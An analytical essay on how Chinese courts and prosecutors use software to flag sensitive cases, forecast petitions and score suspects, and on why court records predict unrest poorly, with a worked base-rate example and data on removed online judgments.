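In Hebei, the province around Beijing, the courts' "Smart Trial 1.0" system uses a party's identity number to find every lawsuit the person has been in, according to the 2017 edition of the annual *Report on Informatization of Chinese Courts*. The stated aim is to avoid repeated, malicious and false litigation. Judges have reason to check for this, since some people do sue over the same debt in two courts, but like any raw count of lawsuits, the search doesn't show who wronged whom. Hebei's high court is also one of the six courts on Papagianneas's list, so it has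 a supervision platform as well. Neither account describes Hebei's courts forecasting petitions.

By the 2020 edition of the report, Hebei's courts had used the system to produce more than 24 million documents, including 1.95 million judgments.

### What the yearbooks report

These informatisation reports are yearbooks from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, and include case studies by court officials. They are the closest thing to a national account of court software, and they present warnings as a routine feature. The 2020 edition lists "automatic labeling and early warning of sensitive cases" among technologies that courts were already using effectively, alongside speech recognition and a tool that blocks risky filings. It also reports that in 2019 the Supreme People's Court's information centre added modules for identifying the four types of cases automatically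 and for tracking key cases.

The yearbook gives the numbers of documents, electronic files and courtrooms, but not the number of sensitive-case warnings or how often they were right. It supports the claim that courts were labelling sensitive cases by 2019, but it is poor evidence that the labelling worked.

One of its examples is a platform built by Heilongjiang's high court that ranks the province's judges, updates the ranking automatically and publishes it. Petitions and public complaints affect a judge's rank, as do case performance and discipline, and the results affect promotion. The platform also puts judges who have misbehaved on a "warning list" and notifies their leaders. A judge might therefore take an alert very seriously, and has one more reason to push a likely petitioner towards a settlement.

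Later publicity has focused on other features. When the academy issued a new report in June 2025, China Daily emphasized accuracy and convenience, and described a translation system that lets litigants in Urumqi use their own languages. Courts may have lost interest in sensitive-case warnings or stopped treating them as news.

### Reports to the Party committee

Some courts also send warnings to the Party committee, the body that runs a province or city. Jilin, a province in the north-east, set up the "Jilin Research Center of Judicial Data Application" to do this. According to the 2017 yearbook, the center analyses case data from all three levels of the province's courts, looks for common problems in social governance, and makes suggestions to the Party committee and the government.

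In the yearbook's main example, the high court studied loan disputes involving the province's rural credit bank and sent the government a report, and provincial leaders issued instructions in response. The example is mundane, which makes it more believable. The intermediate court in Changchun, the provincial capital, also analysed where drug offences happened and what the defendants had in common. Neither example mentions petitioners. A court needs only totals and patterns to give this kind of advice, so it could remove every name before sending it.

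Shanghai's programme is newer and much larger. Jia Yu, president of the city's high court, reported that by June 2024 its courts had broken down 4.83 million judgments, along with complaints and other papers, into more than 1.34 billion data points. They could also draw on over 140 kinds of outside data, including population, vehicle and social insurance records. Judges and staff had proposed more than 6,000 uses for the data, and the courts had built 1,390 models and embedded just over 320 of them in their systems. Only about 5 percent of the proposals had reached that stage, so a model's appearance in a speech or plan is weak evidence that a judge ever sees its output.

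Jia lists petition risk, along with financial and industry risk, among the subjects of reports that courts can generate for the Party committee. His method starts with companies involved in lawsuits, combines data on their identity, behaviour, relationships and property, and looks for patterns across cases. A report concerning Wang would therefore focus on the decorating firm, with its string of wage suits and empty bank account. The firm ought to be the subject of the warning, since it caused the grievance. But the files behind the report would still contain the workers' names and addresses, and an official could find them using only the case numbers.

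City leaders adopted several of the courts' reports, on subjects such as care homes, electric vehicles and finance for private firms. Jia also describes models that alert the social insurance authority to employers who do not pay contributions. Another model checks the court's replies to petitioners and blocks any that lack substance, and petitioners who get a proper answer have less reason to travel to Beijing.

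Shanghai's software also labels "major sensitive cases" automatically, and it sends court leaders the risk factors in particular cases so that they know which to check. It once identified representatives whose clients in criminal cases received suspended sentences far more often than normal. It put them on a monitoring list and now alerts court leaders to check their cases closely. The concern about bribery was sensible, but the software was now flagging people who appear in many cases as well as individual cases, and it could track lawyers who represent petitioners in the same way.

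### Helping a litigant or containing one

The benign account of these systems is easy to believe in Wang's case, because a warning could get him paid from an emergency fund, and then nobody would need to pressure him.

Suppose Wang's mother is suing the county over land it took from her village. Under Yibin's rules, the case could raise a flag because the defendant is a government department. A court leader might then attend the hearing, ask the judge for a report and send the case to the adjudication committee. Each step is lawful and on record, but the judge will understand long before the committee meets that the court's leaders are concerned about the case. Stern, Liebman and colleagues warn in *Automating Fairness* that the rise of algorithmic government and the worldwide assault on judicial authority could be intertwined. A flag like this is one way that could happen, because it shifts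 attention and power from the judge to the leader even though the software decides nothing.

Steering can also favour the person who seems likely to cause trouble, as when a court presses the other side to pay more than it owes. Papagianneas interprets the procedural rights in China's smart court rules similarly in his thesis. He argues that courts meet litigants' needs largely to keep losing parties from protesting, and that the party-state can withdraw those rights when it sees fit.

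There is much less evidence that courts warn the police about litigants, which is the most alarming possibility. The alerts in Yibin and Jiangxi go to court leaders and higher courts. The published examples from Jilin and Shanghai's reports to Party leaders concern banks, industries and types of crime. The 2020 yearbook mentions courts working with police and prosecutors on a shared platform for handling cases. A warning about Wang could be sent through such a platform, but none of these accounts describes that happening.

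Police involvement can also be justified. A divorce file may contain threats and photographs of injuries. A court could use the patent's method to learn from past cases in which a litigant went on to attack a spouse, a neighbour or a judge, and then warn both the police and the person in danger. Such attacks are hard to predict because they are rare, but an accurate warning would protect a particular person, while a warning about a petition mostly protects an official's record.

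Since the same software can support any of these uses, the details of a system matter more than its label. One such detail is what triggers an alert. A court can correct a missed deadline, a failed enforcement or a reply that ignores the complaint, but it can't correct facts about the parties, such as the number of claimants, the identity of the defendant or a history of petitions. Yibin's list includes both kinds of trigger.

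The responses on offer matter just as much. Every measure in Yibin's menu acts on the judge or the proceedings, so a leader can calm Wang down only by influencing how the court handles his case. If the menu included an application to the unpaid-wages fund, the same alert could get Wang his money without affecting the judgment. Performance rules also affect which option people choose. A court that penalizes judges for every petition gives them a reason to keep litigants quiet by any means, whereas penalizing them only for justified complaints would make deciding the case correctly their safest course.

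Wang could check some of this himself if the court told him about the alert and the reason for it. As Papagianneas describes Yibin's procedure, the parties have no role in it. The court could easily write an honest notice about a missed deadline, telling him that it has taken too long and that a senior judge is looking into the delay. An honest notice that he had been flagged as a possible petitioner would be much harder to write, and if the court were unwilling to send it, that would be a reason to question the system.

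The system's designers also choose whether the flag remains after the case ends. Deleting it when Wang gets his wages limits the warning to that lawsuit, but if the court keeps it under his identity number, the next judge he appears before may see it, even in a case about a parking accident.

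## Court and criminal records in risk assessments of individuals

A flag kept under Wang Jun's identity number is a record about Wang himself, whatever the outcome of the lawsuit that produced it. China's civil courts have published little about assessing people in this way. The criminal justice system is more open about it, because prosecutors have to predict what suspects will do if released, and in Shanghai they use software to help make those predictions.

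### Shanghai's 206 System

In 2017 the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, the national body above the local political-legal committees, told Shanghai to develop software for handling criminal cases. Ryan and colleagues report that the software, known as the 206 System after an early code name, launched in 2019. Shanghai's high court developed it with iFlyTek. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, more than 400 officials from the courts, the procuratorate and the police advised about 300 of the company's staff on the legal standards the code should apply.

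The system's official aim was to prevent wrongful convictions, which state media blamed on weak or illegal evidence, careless examination, and differences between officials. Caixin Global's *Could AI Transform China's Legal System?* (2017) described the system, then still in testing, as a way to find holes and contradictions in evidence. The software also checks that the file contains each required piece of evidence. In 2019 a Shanghai police officer said that it made it impossible for the police to invent or omit evidence. The check is useful for catching missing documents, but the officer's claim is too strong because the software can confirm that a confession is in the file without showing how officers obtained it.

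The system joins data from the police, prosecutors and courts, which have always passed papers to one another. On the joint platform, details that a police officer enters early in a case can influence a prosecutor's decision about custody and, months later, a sentence suggested to the judge.

### More than fifty variables

One of the system's functions is to assess a suspect's "social danger", a term from Chinese criminal procedure law. Under that law, prosecutors approve an arrest when bail would not be enough to prevent such danger. Arrest here means custody that can last until trial. The law lists the dangers as new crimes, threats to national security, public safety or social order, tampering with evidence or witnesses, revenge on a victim or accuser, and suicide or flight. The system gives its assessment to prosecutors deciding on arrest and to judges considering a suspended sentence.

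Legal scholars Wanqiang Wu and Xifen Lin obtained inside access and data from Shanghai's prosecutors. In *Access to technology, access to justice* (2025), they studied three uses of the system and raised doubts about its accuracy, how much officials used it and how far outsiders could examine it. Ryan and colleagues draw on this research for the fullest account of how the system assesses suspects. Between 2018 and 2021, decisions on arrest, bail, summons and surveillance at home rested on more than 50 "formal and informal evaluation variables", including the seriousness of the alleged crime and whether the suspect admitted it, as well as the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history.

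A later summary by Wu and Lin (2026), in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, instead links the 50-odd variables to sentence recommendations, and mentions employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the accused. The same fields could easily serve both purposes. Neither account gives the weights, so it is unclear whether a suspect's assets matter nearly as much as the offence or hardly at all.

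Suppose Wang goes to the firm's gate to ask for his money, gets into a scuffle with a guard and breaks the man's wrist. The police detain him for intentional injury. He has no savings, and no job because the site has closed. He missed two loan payments while he waited for his wages, and the guard has not forgiven him, partly because Wang can't afford to compensate him. Most of what counts against him follows from the firm not paying the wages that the court has already confirmed it owes him. If the firm's owner had injured the guard in the same way, he would have had a business, a flat and money to settle with the guard.

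Some of these variables are still reasonable, since a person with a job and a home has more reason to stay and face trial. The US federal Bail Reform Act also requires judges to consider a defendant's employment and criminal history, and American tools for predicting reoffending use criminal history too (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*).

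Credit history could bring civil court records into the assessment. Ryan and colleagues list it as a variable in Shanghai but do not define it. A person on the list of judgment debtors has a bad record in the social credit system. If Shanghai's variable covers that record, and not only bank loans, losing a civil case and failing to pay could help keep someone in custody on an unrelated criminal charge.

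The training data pose a more basic problem. Past files show whom prosecutors detained and what sentences judges imposed, but not what the detained suspects would have done on bail. A model trained on such files therefore learns to predict prosecutors' decisions rather than how dangerous a suspect is. If Shanghai's prosecutors used to detain migrant workers more readily than locals, the model will rate migrants as more dangerous, and the next prosecutor will see that rating as evidence. Wu and Lin warn that systems trained on biased history may entrench that bias. Ryan and colleagues think Uyghurs are most at risk, but they present this as a likely effect and have not measured it.

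Wu and Lin also found that the system appears to reduce arbitrary detention and make sentencing more consistent. Both findings can be true, because a common standard restrains the harshest prosecutors in the city even if it reproduces the prejudices of the average one.

### What the defence is not told

In 87 percent of Chinese criminal cases, the accused pleads guilty in return for a lighter recommended sentence. Wu and Lin describe how prosecutors may use the system in these negotiations. A prosecutor could tell Wang that the software predicts a sentence of three to five years, and offer to recommend the lower end if he pleads guilty now. Wang has no way to check whether that range fairly summarizes past sentences.

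Defence lawyers have no access to the risk assessment system, cannot challenge its algorithms, and often don't know that anyone is using it. Defendants learned the final recommendation, but prosecutors did not fully disclose the data behind it, the models, the developer's qualifications or the accuracy figures. The accuracy figures would help Wang most, because if they showed that most suspects with his rating had come to court when on bail, his lawyer could argue that Wang would too.

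The suppliers treat their algorithms as trade secrets. American defendants face the same obstacle because private companies make most of the tools that state governments use. In the New York case *Flores v. Stanford*, an expert witness examined COMPAS, a widely used tool for predicting reoffending, but under strict confidentiality terms. Nguyen and colleagues note that such access requires a judge's order. A Shanghai lawyer who hasn't been told that the 206 System was used in a case would not know to request one.

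The stage before trial matters even more because Chinese courts rarely acquit. Ryan and colleagues cite official figures showing that 418 people were acquitted nationwide in 2024. Once prosecutors have charged Wang, the main uncertainties are his sentence and whether he waits for it at home.

Wu and Lin report that cases in which prosecutors used the system took 23 percent less time, and that judges accepted 75.8 percent of the sentencing recommendations made with its help, against 65.6 percent of the others. But prosecutors may have used it more often on simple cases, which are quicker anyway and leave less to disagree about. Judges can also consult the system, and if a judge and a prosecutor have both seen the same recommendation, their agreement is not evidence that it was right.

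In their fieldwork, Wu and Lin saw an "anchoring effect" in which prosecutors who saw the software's number first found it very hard to move away from it, even when the facts of the case called for a different sentence. They also found that officials could blame the system or its developer if something went wrong. They propose that judges form a view of the case before looking at the recommendation, which would cost almost nothing, and that the defence have access to the same tools.

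### Language models in the prosecutors' offices

Shanghai's prosecutors have since moved in the other direction. The city's procuratorate began training large language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023, added another model in 2024 and adopted DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, in March 2025. Ryan and colleagues think these models probably work with the 206 System. The software reviews evidence, recommends sentences and tracks prosecutors who "deviate" from its advice.

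If the model recommends prosecution and the prosecutor wants to drop the case, the prosecutor has to explain why, fill in an approval form and send it to a superior. The same happens if the model recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation. Every office needs some check on favours to well-connected suspects, and requiring a written reason is a good one. But in both examples the lenient prosecutor has to do the extra work, while a prosecutor who agrees with a harsh recommendation can go on to the next file. If prosecutors who are harsher than the model don't have to explain their decisions, the system will push sentences upwards without anyone having decided that they should rise.

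Judges have better protection on paper than prosecutors, because the Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions allow them to refuse AI assistance and do not apply to prosecutors.

Other provinces have followed Shanghai. In April 2025, Anhui introduced an iFlyTek system for theft, injury, traffic accident and dangerous driving cases. According to official reports, it has cut prosecutors' review time by 50 to 70 percent. Similar iFlyTek systems operate in places including Guizhou, Henan, Shenzhen and Xinjiang.

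### Prediction with and without a charge

By the time the 206 System rates Wang as dangerous, the police have already accused him of a specific act against a guard. The law defines what the prosecutor must decide, an official signs the decision, and the rating has no further use once the case ends. A forecast that Wang will petition in Beijing has none of these limits. Shanghai's assessment of criminal suspects therefore does not prove that it assesses litigants or petitioners who have not been charged.

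Criminal and political risk assessments can overlap. The law requires prosecutors to consider danger to "social order," among other dangers, and the police sometimes bring criminal charges against persistent petitioners. A petitioner who has been charged enters the 206 System like any other suspect, and the political judgment is then made within the criminal case.

Convicted people are also assessed in prison. In March 2025 Fujian's prison administration announced that it was using DeepSeek to build a "knowledge graph" of prisoners from their characteristics, communications, family background and risk reports, to predict trends and manage prisoners more precisely. Tipsoft Technology, a supplier of prison software, advertises scores for how hard a prisoner will be to reform, how dangerous he is and how vicious. The scores draw on his basic details, data on his crime and a personality test.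 A viciousness score seems more likely to be used to justify harsh treatment than to prevent an attack, though prisons do need to know who might attack a cellmate.

Outside prison, the police run databases that cover everyone. Zhejiang province's "Police Cloud", first tested during the 2016 G20 summit in Hangzhou, held more than 600 categories of data by late 2019. Officers could use a national identity number to look up someone's medical records, deliveries, hotel stays and travelling companions. A similar system planned in Weihai, a city in Shandong, was to include petitioners' names and the reasons for their complaints, from the petition bureau, and the names and addresses of convicted people, from the justice bureau.

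In a city with such a system, the police could know that Wang had petitioned, why, and whether he had a conviction, without access to court files. They would still lack details found only in the civil file, such as the sum he is owed, the failed search for the firm's assets and the signed statements of his workmates.

### Patents for scoring people

Several Chinese institutions have proposed software to assess people who have not been charged with a crime. China Media Project collected some of their patents, most from 2025. The patents show which facts about a person the inventors considered warning signs, but they are not evidence that the software has been used.

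In an August 2025 patent, Guizhou Normal University proposed predicting "social governance incidents" using reports on individuals. Its factors include a criminal record, drug use, serious mental illness, tense family relations, "personality traits", "long-term emotional states" and "degree of exposure to negative cultural influences". The patent does not specify how to measure exposure to such influences. China Media Project points out that it isn't clear how the method would treat a person with a minor conviction, or one whose family relations are tense because of an abusive parent. If Wang were convicted over the guard's wrist, the model might record only "criminal record: yes", as it would for an armed robber.

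The Southwestern University of Political Science and Law, in Chongqing, designed a system specifically for petitioners. Cameras and noise sensors would monitor the rooms where people meet officials, and the software would alert the police when it detected heightened emotion in a voice or face. It would also consider "Life Observations". According to China Media Project, a person counts as high risk if they spread inflammatory comments on social media more than three times in a month, have had no steady job for over a year, have no social security, are homeless, or do not leave home for seven days or more.

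Wang could easily count as high risk. Four angry posts about the firm in one month would be enough, if an official considered them inflammatory. So would a week in bed with flu, if a neighbour reported it. Some building firms don't enrol their workers in social insurance, and if Wang's employers hadn't enrolled him, their omission would also make him high risk. These conditions are at least as much signs of poverty and bad luck as of danger, and they are common among people who have good reason to petition.

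Protecting staff is a legitimate purpose, because officials who deal with desperate people sometimes face violence. The patent *Intelligent early warning method based on deep learning* also proposed rating visitors' negative emotions and how dangerous they were, so that guards could step in before anyone got hurt. A raised voice might be relevant to that purpose, but whether the visitor has had a steady job for the past year is not. Including job history goes beyond assessing the risk of violence at the meeting to judging the visitor as a person.

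The alarm may also be unreliable. Biometric Update's *Face biometrics privacy lawsuit goes ahead in China* cites research by the Association for Psychological Science suggesting that facial expressions are not a reliable guide to how people feel, let alone to what they will do. A petitioner who has to keep explaining that nobody has paid him may well raise his voice out of mere frustration, and the police would get an alert about him.

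The patents differ in how close they come to using court records.

| Proposer | What the system would assess | Input closest to a court record |
|---|---|---|
| Guizhou Normal University | People who might cause an "incident" | Criminal record |
| Southwestern University of Political Science and Law | Petitioners | None |
| Songshan Laboratory, Henan | "Focus groups", including migrant workers and parolees | Parole status and "government records" |
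| Zhejiang Provincial Post & Telecom | Residents' behaviour and social risks | None; it uses phone locations |
| Fujian Jieyun Software | Disputes and negative language | Recordings from unnamed authorities |
| A private company in Shenzhen | Risks to urban safety | None; it uses social media |

China Media Project's descriptions of these systems don't mention civil lawsuits or list a court database as a source. Courts issue criminal verdicts and approve parole, but police and justice bureaus also hold this information, so the Guizhou and Songshan systems could work without court files. "Government records" and recordings from "authorities" may include court material, but the terms are too vague to tell. On this evidence, the inventors wanted the kind of data that courts produce, but did not specifically want the courts' own files.

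The Guizhou patent names OpenAI's GPT models as its "core reasoning tool". OpenAI blocked individual users in China in 2024, but China Media Project notes that businesses there could still reach its models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The Shenzhen company chose a model from Meta's Llama family, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI or Microsoft could in principle detect and block such use of their services, but Meta cannot take back a downloaded model. The Shenzhen proposal is mainly about natural disasters and city infrastructure, although a tool that searches social media for "negative sentiment" could equally be used to find political anger. China Media Project expects most such projects to use Chinese models, which are improving fast and don't require sending sensitive data to a foreign company.

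### Detention in Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform put into practice what these patents only propose, and police in Xinjiang have used its flags as grounds for detention. It is the best-documented Chinese system that combines records to assess individuals, because outsiders have studied a copy of the officers' app and leaked official documents.

The platform in Xinjiang sent its alerts directly to the police, and even having too many children could trigger one. According to Ryan and colleagues, early versions wrongly rated some people as high risk or confused them with others, and the police had orders to follow the platform without question. Anyone wrongly flagged would have had to persuade an officer to disobey those orders. Court software in the rest of China presents its results as advice that users may reject, but this protects people only if officials are free to reject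 it, and a single order took that freedom away from the police in Xinjiang.

Court records had no visible part in the Xinjiang detentions. The reasons the Blavatnik School gives concern family size, VPNs and fuel, not lawsuits or convictions. The police hold criminal records and may well have used them too, but neither the School nor Ryan and colleagues mention it. If a flag was enough to detain someone, the police did not need a court's judgment afterwards either. Xinjiang therefore offers strong evidence that a Chinese police force has detained people because of combined data, but almost none about the reuse of court files.

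It also suggests that a government determined to use preventive detention does not need court data. The civil file would be more useful to officials who want to know about a specific grievance, like Wang's, and whom else it affects.

### iFlyTek, from the police to the prisons

iFlyTek, now subject to American export controls, has worked at every stage of Chinese criminal justice. It has added facial recognition to its original voice software, and its technology serves the police in mass surveillance and public security work. One of its subsidiaries was still maintaining the 206 System in August 2025. It also supplies courts, other provinces' prosecutors and prisons. By October 2024 its language model, Spark, was running in 89 judicial bodies, including the 28 courts already mentioned.

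Ryan and colleagues conclude that no sharp boundaries separate the systems used for surveillance, policing, prosecution, trial and prison, and describe the seamless integration of their data as a major goal of the Chinese government. The government does have this goal, but the use of a shared supplier such as iFlyTek doesn't show how much of the data it has integrated. Two iFlyTek customers might keep their data on separate networks, under separate contracts, and never exchange a file.

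The 206 System moves data between the police, prosecutors and courts in criminal cases. The evidence for this is the system's design and use, regardless of how many companies built it. In March 2025 a report on the police of Bengbu, in Anhui, also mentioned a "206 System". This suggests that the police there used the system or one like it, though the name alone does not show what data they could see.

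Using the same supplier for two systems does make them cheaper to connect. The supplier's engineers know both, and the databases may already label a name, a charge or an identity number in the same way. If Shanghai's leaders wanted to send the names of unpaid civil claimants to the police, iFlyTek could probably do it faster than two companies that had never worked together. They would still have to make that decision and pay for the work, and somebody would have to write down which fields to send. That specification, or a maintenance contract for the link, would be much stronger evidence of a connection than the supplier's name on both systems. Such a document would matter most in Xinjiang, where police have used both iFlyTek's technology for criminal cases and a platform that flags people for detention. No published account describes a connection between the two.

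## Whether court records can predict unrest

Connecting court files to police databases would give officials more information about Wang Jun, but it would not ensure that a warning about him was correct. The published accounts of the warning systems in Yibin, Jiangxi and Shanghai contain no figures for how many alerts proved correct. Arithmetic can still show how accurate such a system would need to be, and the way courts produce their records suggests that this accuracy would be hard to achieve.

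### False alarms when trouble is rare

Suppose the courts of one province take on 100,000 new cases in a year, and 200 of them lead to a protest or repeated petitions. These invented numbers give a base rate, the share of all cases with either outcome, of 0.2 percent. The courts buy a model that correctly flags 80 percent of the 200 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other cases.

| | Leads to trouble | Does not | All cases |
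|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 4,990 | 5,150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 94,810 | 94,850 |
| All cases | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The model's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, is 160 out of 5,150, or about 3 percent. The model wrongly flags only a small share of harmless cases, but there are 499 harmless cases for every one that leads to trouble, so it still produces thousands of wrong alerts. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of real trouble the model catches and *f* the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags, precision is *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

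If engineers cut false flags to 0.5 percent of harmless cases, the model would raise 499 wrong alerts, and the share of alerts that are right would rise to about 24 percent. For half the alerts to be right, the model could wrongly flag only 0.16 percent of harmless cases. The easiest way to cut false flags is to raise the score that triggers an alert, but the model then misses more real cases. If reaching the 0.5 percent rate meant catching 40 percent of real cases instead of 80, 14 percent of alerts would be right.

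A vendor could make the first model sound much better by saying it is right in 95 percent of cases, but a program that never flagged anyone would be right in 99.8 percent.

### Who pays for a false alarm

An official might still want the model with 3 percent precision. A case it flags is about 15 times as likely to lead to trouble as one picked at random, and the office would find four fifths of the cases that lead to trouble by reviewing a twentieth of its caseload. At an hour per alert, a year's alerts would keep about three clerks busy.

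The list contains about 31 wrong alerts for each right one. Even if every visit worked, visiting everyone on it would be worthwhile only if a missed petition harmed the office more than 31 times as much as a needless visit. A township leader who could lose a promotion over one banner in Beijing, and who already has grid workers on the payroll, may well judge that it does. The office has to consider the harm to the 4,990 people visited needlessly only if they can sue it, tell a newspaper or vote against its leader, and people who never learn of the alert can do none of these things.

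Even a good model would make many mistakes if applied nationwide. Chinese courts concluded 36.2 million matters in 2025, according to the Supreme People's Court's 2026 work report. At the same base rate, a model that wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless cases would produce about 1.8 million false alerts a year, and one that wrongly flagged 0.5 percent would produce about 180,000.

How much this matters depends on how officials respond to an alert. If a judge has to check whether Wang's employer still has any money, a false alarm takes a few minutes and might do some good. If police visit the flagged households, they visit 31 for no reason and one because someone there was going to complain to the government, which is legal.

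### What a petition measures

The most convenient label for training such a model is a past petition, but a petition is evidence only that a person complained through an official channel. Petitioning in Beijing requires a train fare, time off work and some belief that officials will respond. One of Wang's workmates may be angrier than he is but have gone home to look after his parents instead of petitioning.

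Suppose that city residents and migrant workers have the same grievances, but residents petition twice as often because they live near the petition office. The model will rate residents as twice as risky. If the city uses the scores to distribute emergency money, migrants will get too little. If it uses them to decide whom the police visit, residents will get too many visits. The error harms different groups depending on how the scores are used, so nobody can correct it without first deciding what the scores are for.

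Officials also influence the number of petitions. In the work report, the Supreme People's Court said that its judges made 3,959 trips to hear cases in the provinces in 2025, several times as many as the year before, and that related petitions fell by 23.9 percent. The judges may have solved problems close to people's homes, which would be an improvement. Some people may also have complained to a visiting judge instead of travelling to the capital. A model trained on petitioners' trips to Beijing would classify both groups as content.

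Judges' own fear of unrest distorts the records further. In Tim Wang's interview *Transparency, AI, and the Future of Chinese Courts*, Benjamin Liebman, who teaches Chinese law at Columbia, pointed out that Chinese courts are supposed to consider the possibility of social unrest and the needs of weaker parties, and he found it hard to see how an algorithm could do the same. This also makes prediction harder. If a judge awards an angry claimant a little extra to keep him quiet, the file will show an ordinary win followed by no petition. A model trained on it will predict that people with that kind of claim are unlikely to cause trouble, even though this claimant stayed quiet because of the extra money.

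### When officials act on the forecast

An alert that prevents a petition can look like a false alarm, as with the patent for predicting complaints about courts, so effective help can greatly lower a model's measured accuracy. In the invented province, if officials respond to every alert with real help and prevent three quarters of the 160 petitions or protests that the model correctly foresaw, only 40 of the 5,150 flagged cases lead to trouble. The measured precision then falls from 3 percent to 0.8 percent. Another 40 cases that the model missed also lead to trouble, so the share of real cases it appears to catch falls from 80 percent to 50 percent.

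Harassment has the opposite effect. If officials threaten everyone on the list, prevent nothing, and anger 1 percent of the harmless people enough that they go to Beijing to complain about the visit, flagged cases will produce about 50 more petitions. The measured precision will rise to 4 percent. An office that judged the software by its hit rate would therefore rate it higher because the visits had provoked petitions.

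A model retrained on files from the year when plasterers with unpaid judgments received real help would stop flagging them. They would then lose that help and petition again.

The standard solution is to choose some alerts at random and not act on them. If the province did this with a tenth of its alerts, it would have 515 untouched alerts after a year, of which about 16 should come true. Chance alone could easily make that 8 or 24, so the courts would know only that the precision was between about 1.6 and 4.7 percent. Unlike withholding police visits, withholding wage payments for this test would harm people.

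The Supreme People's Court already counts disputes that it says were prevented. According to its work report, courts in Chongqing decided a model case and then organised mediation, and 959 households settled with a property developer. The report says this dissolved more than 2,000 potential disputes. The settlement may have been excellent for the households, but nobody can observe how many of them would otherwise have sued, let alone protested, so the figure is not evidence that a forecast was right.

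### Disputes the courts never record

Many of the disputes that worry the Party most never produce a normal case file, because courts refuse them or officials settle them first. Changes in procedure also affect which disputes appear in the data. Until 2025, Chinese courts usually tried mediation before registering a case. They now register the case first, but disputes settled by a mediator at this stage are left out of the official count of trial and enforcement cases. The Supreme People's Court adjusted both years' figures to make them comparable. A model that used the raw figures from before and after the change would be comparing different sets of disputes.

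Drawing on fieldwork and documents, Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, reports that, according to litigants, filing systems that look for keywords may reject complex or unusual claims. A wage claim like Wang's has a standard form and would probably be accepted. A complaint from a group of villagers about a land sale, a missing compensation payment and a beating might not fit any of the categories. The model would then learn mostly from simple, standard disputes.

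Selection can also create patterns in court records that do not exist outside the courthouse. Statisticians call this collider bias, and Benjamin Minhao Chen (2025) illustrates it in *Big Data Cannot Answer All Questions About Chinese Courts* with a car that will not start because of a dead battery or an empty tank. The two causes are unrelated across all cars, but they become linked when we look only at cars that have broken down, because one with petrol in the tank very probably has a dead battery.

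The same can happen with unpaid workers. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, half owed a large sum and half a small one, and each half has equal numbers of stubborn and easygoing people. Everyone owed a large sum sues, but only the stubborn sue over a small one. One in five of the stubborn later petitions, and the easygoing never do. Ten percent of each half therefore petitions, so the size of the debt makes no difference among all 1,000 workers. But among the workers in the court's files, 20 percent of those with small claims petition, compared with 10 percent of those with large ones.

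A model trained on the files would correctly rate people with small claims as riskier than others who had sued. A district government would be mistaken to apply the model to workers who had not sued, or to conclude that small debts cause petitions. A model trained on court data might therefore work tolerably well for warning a court about its own cases but fail when officials use it to watch a neighbourhood.

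Stern and colleagues found in 2021 that Chinese courts used technology to strengthen social control, but that their data were incomplete and their algorithms often untested, which complicates the common picture of China as a model of digital authoritarianism. They also warned that algorithmic analysis could create new blind spots in the state's view of its own officials and citizens. The courts have since acquired language models and a national platform, so their data are surely better now. But Liebman asked in the interview who checks whether an algorithm is correct, and that is still a good question. He noted that academics, journalists and civil society groups do some of this checking in the United States, and that China lacks such independent voices.

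The warning about blind spots may have become more relevant. One provincial high court told Luo it was moving from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Judges have to explain a draft that departs from similar cases, and some in Jiangsu described their drafting platform as "multiple-choice justice". A judge who wants to avoid trouble will write what the software expects. If every judgment follows a template, judges are more likely to leave out an unusual fact that might have warned a reader about the next dispute.

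### Gaps in the published judgments

Outsiders who want to test whether court records can predict unrest have depended on China Judgments Online, a public website. Wu and Yang, in *Missing Cases in China's Courts*, report that it held more than 166 million judgments as of July 2026, but courts have always differed greatly in how much they upload. Zuo and Wang (2020), in *Judicial Big Data and Big-Data-Based Legal Research in China*, cite a count for 2014 and 2015 in which the share of concluded cases that appeared online ranged from 15 percent in Tibet to 78 percent in Shaanxi, and was about 46 percent nationwide. They found about two thirds of Sichuan's cases from 2017 and 2018 online.

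Zuo and Wang distinguish two kinds of missing cases. The rules keep state secrets, juvenile crime, divorces and most mediated cases off the site. Other cases are missing because an appeal is pending, a clerk is behind on uploads or a court does not bother to post them. They call this second kind random, which is too generous. Liebman agrees in the interview that slow offices explain some missing cases, but says there is good evidence that courts hold back sensitive ones, such as those involving powerful companies. An earlier study by Liebman, Roberts and colleagues (2020) found that court level, local income, population and mediation rates did not fully explain why disclosure varied among courts.

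Researchers can use case numbers to estimate how many cases are missing from the published records. If the highest serial number among a court's published civil judgments for one year is 900 but only 300 judgments appear, about two thirds are missing. *Addressing Missingness in Serialized Bureaucratic Data* (2025) uses the order of such records, and an earlier version estimated publication rates separately for the criminal and administrative divisions of local courts. These estimates don't show what the missing cases were about.

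Even a full set of judgments would cover only part of each court record, because courts never published the complaint, the evidence or the hearing transcript. If Wang threatened to go to Beijing, the threat would be in the transcript.

### The removals after 2021

In the summer of 2021, Chinese social media users noticed that categories of judgments had disappeared from the site. They included death sentences, state security cases and convictions for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a charge that the authorities sometimes use against peaceful dissidents and petitioners. Liebman, Stern and colleagues (*Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts*, 2023) had a dataset of 42 million judgments that courts had published up to September 2018, so they could see which of those criminal cases had since been removed.

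The study found that officials had probably removed cases for several overlapping reasons, often in reaction to events. The courts cared about their image at home and abroad and their relations with other Party and state bodies, and they worried about revealing social problems and inspiring copycat crimes. A few sensitive cases could also lead officials to delete every case in the same category, most of them routine. Officials removed hundreds of thousands of judgments through this process, which the study calls "sensitivity contagion".

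New uploads fell too. The study counted the judgments on the site in October 2023 by the year in which courts had decided them.

| Type of case | Decided in 2019 | Decided in 2021 | Decided in 2022 | Fall, 2019 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 14.4 million | 9.6 million | 4.9 million | 66 percent |
| Criminal | 1.48 million | 635,000 | 177,000 | 88 percent |
| Administrative | 556,000 | 102,000 | 854 | 99.8 percent |

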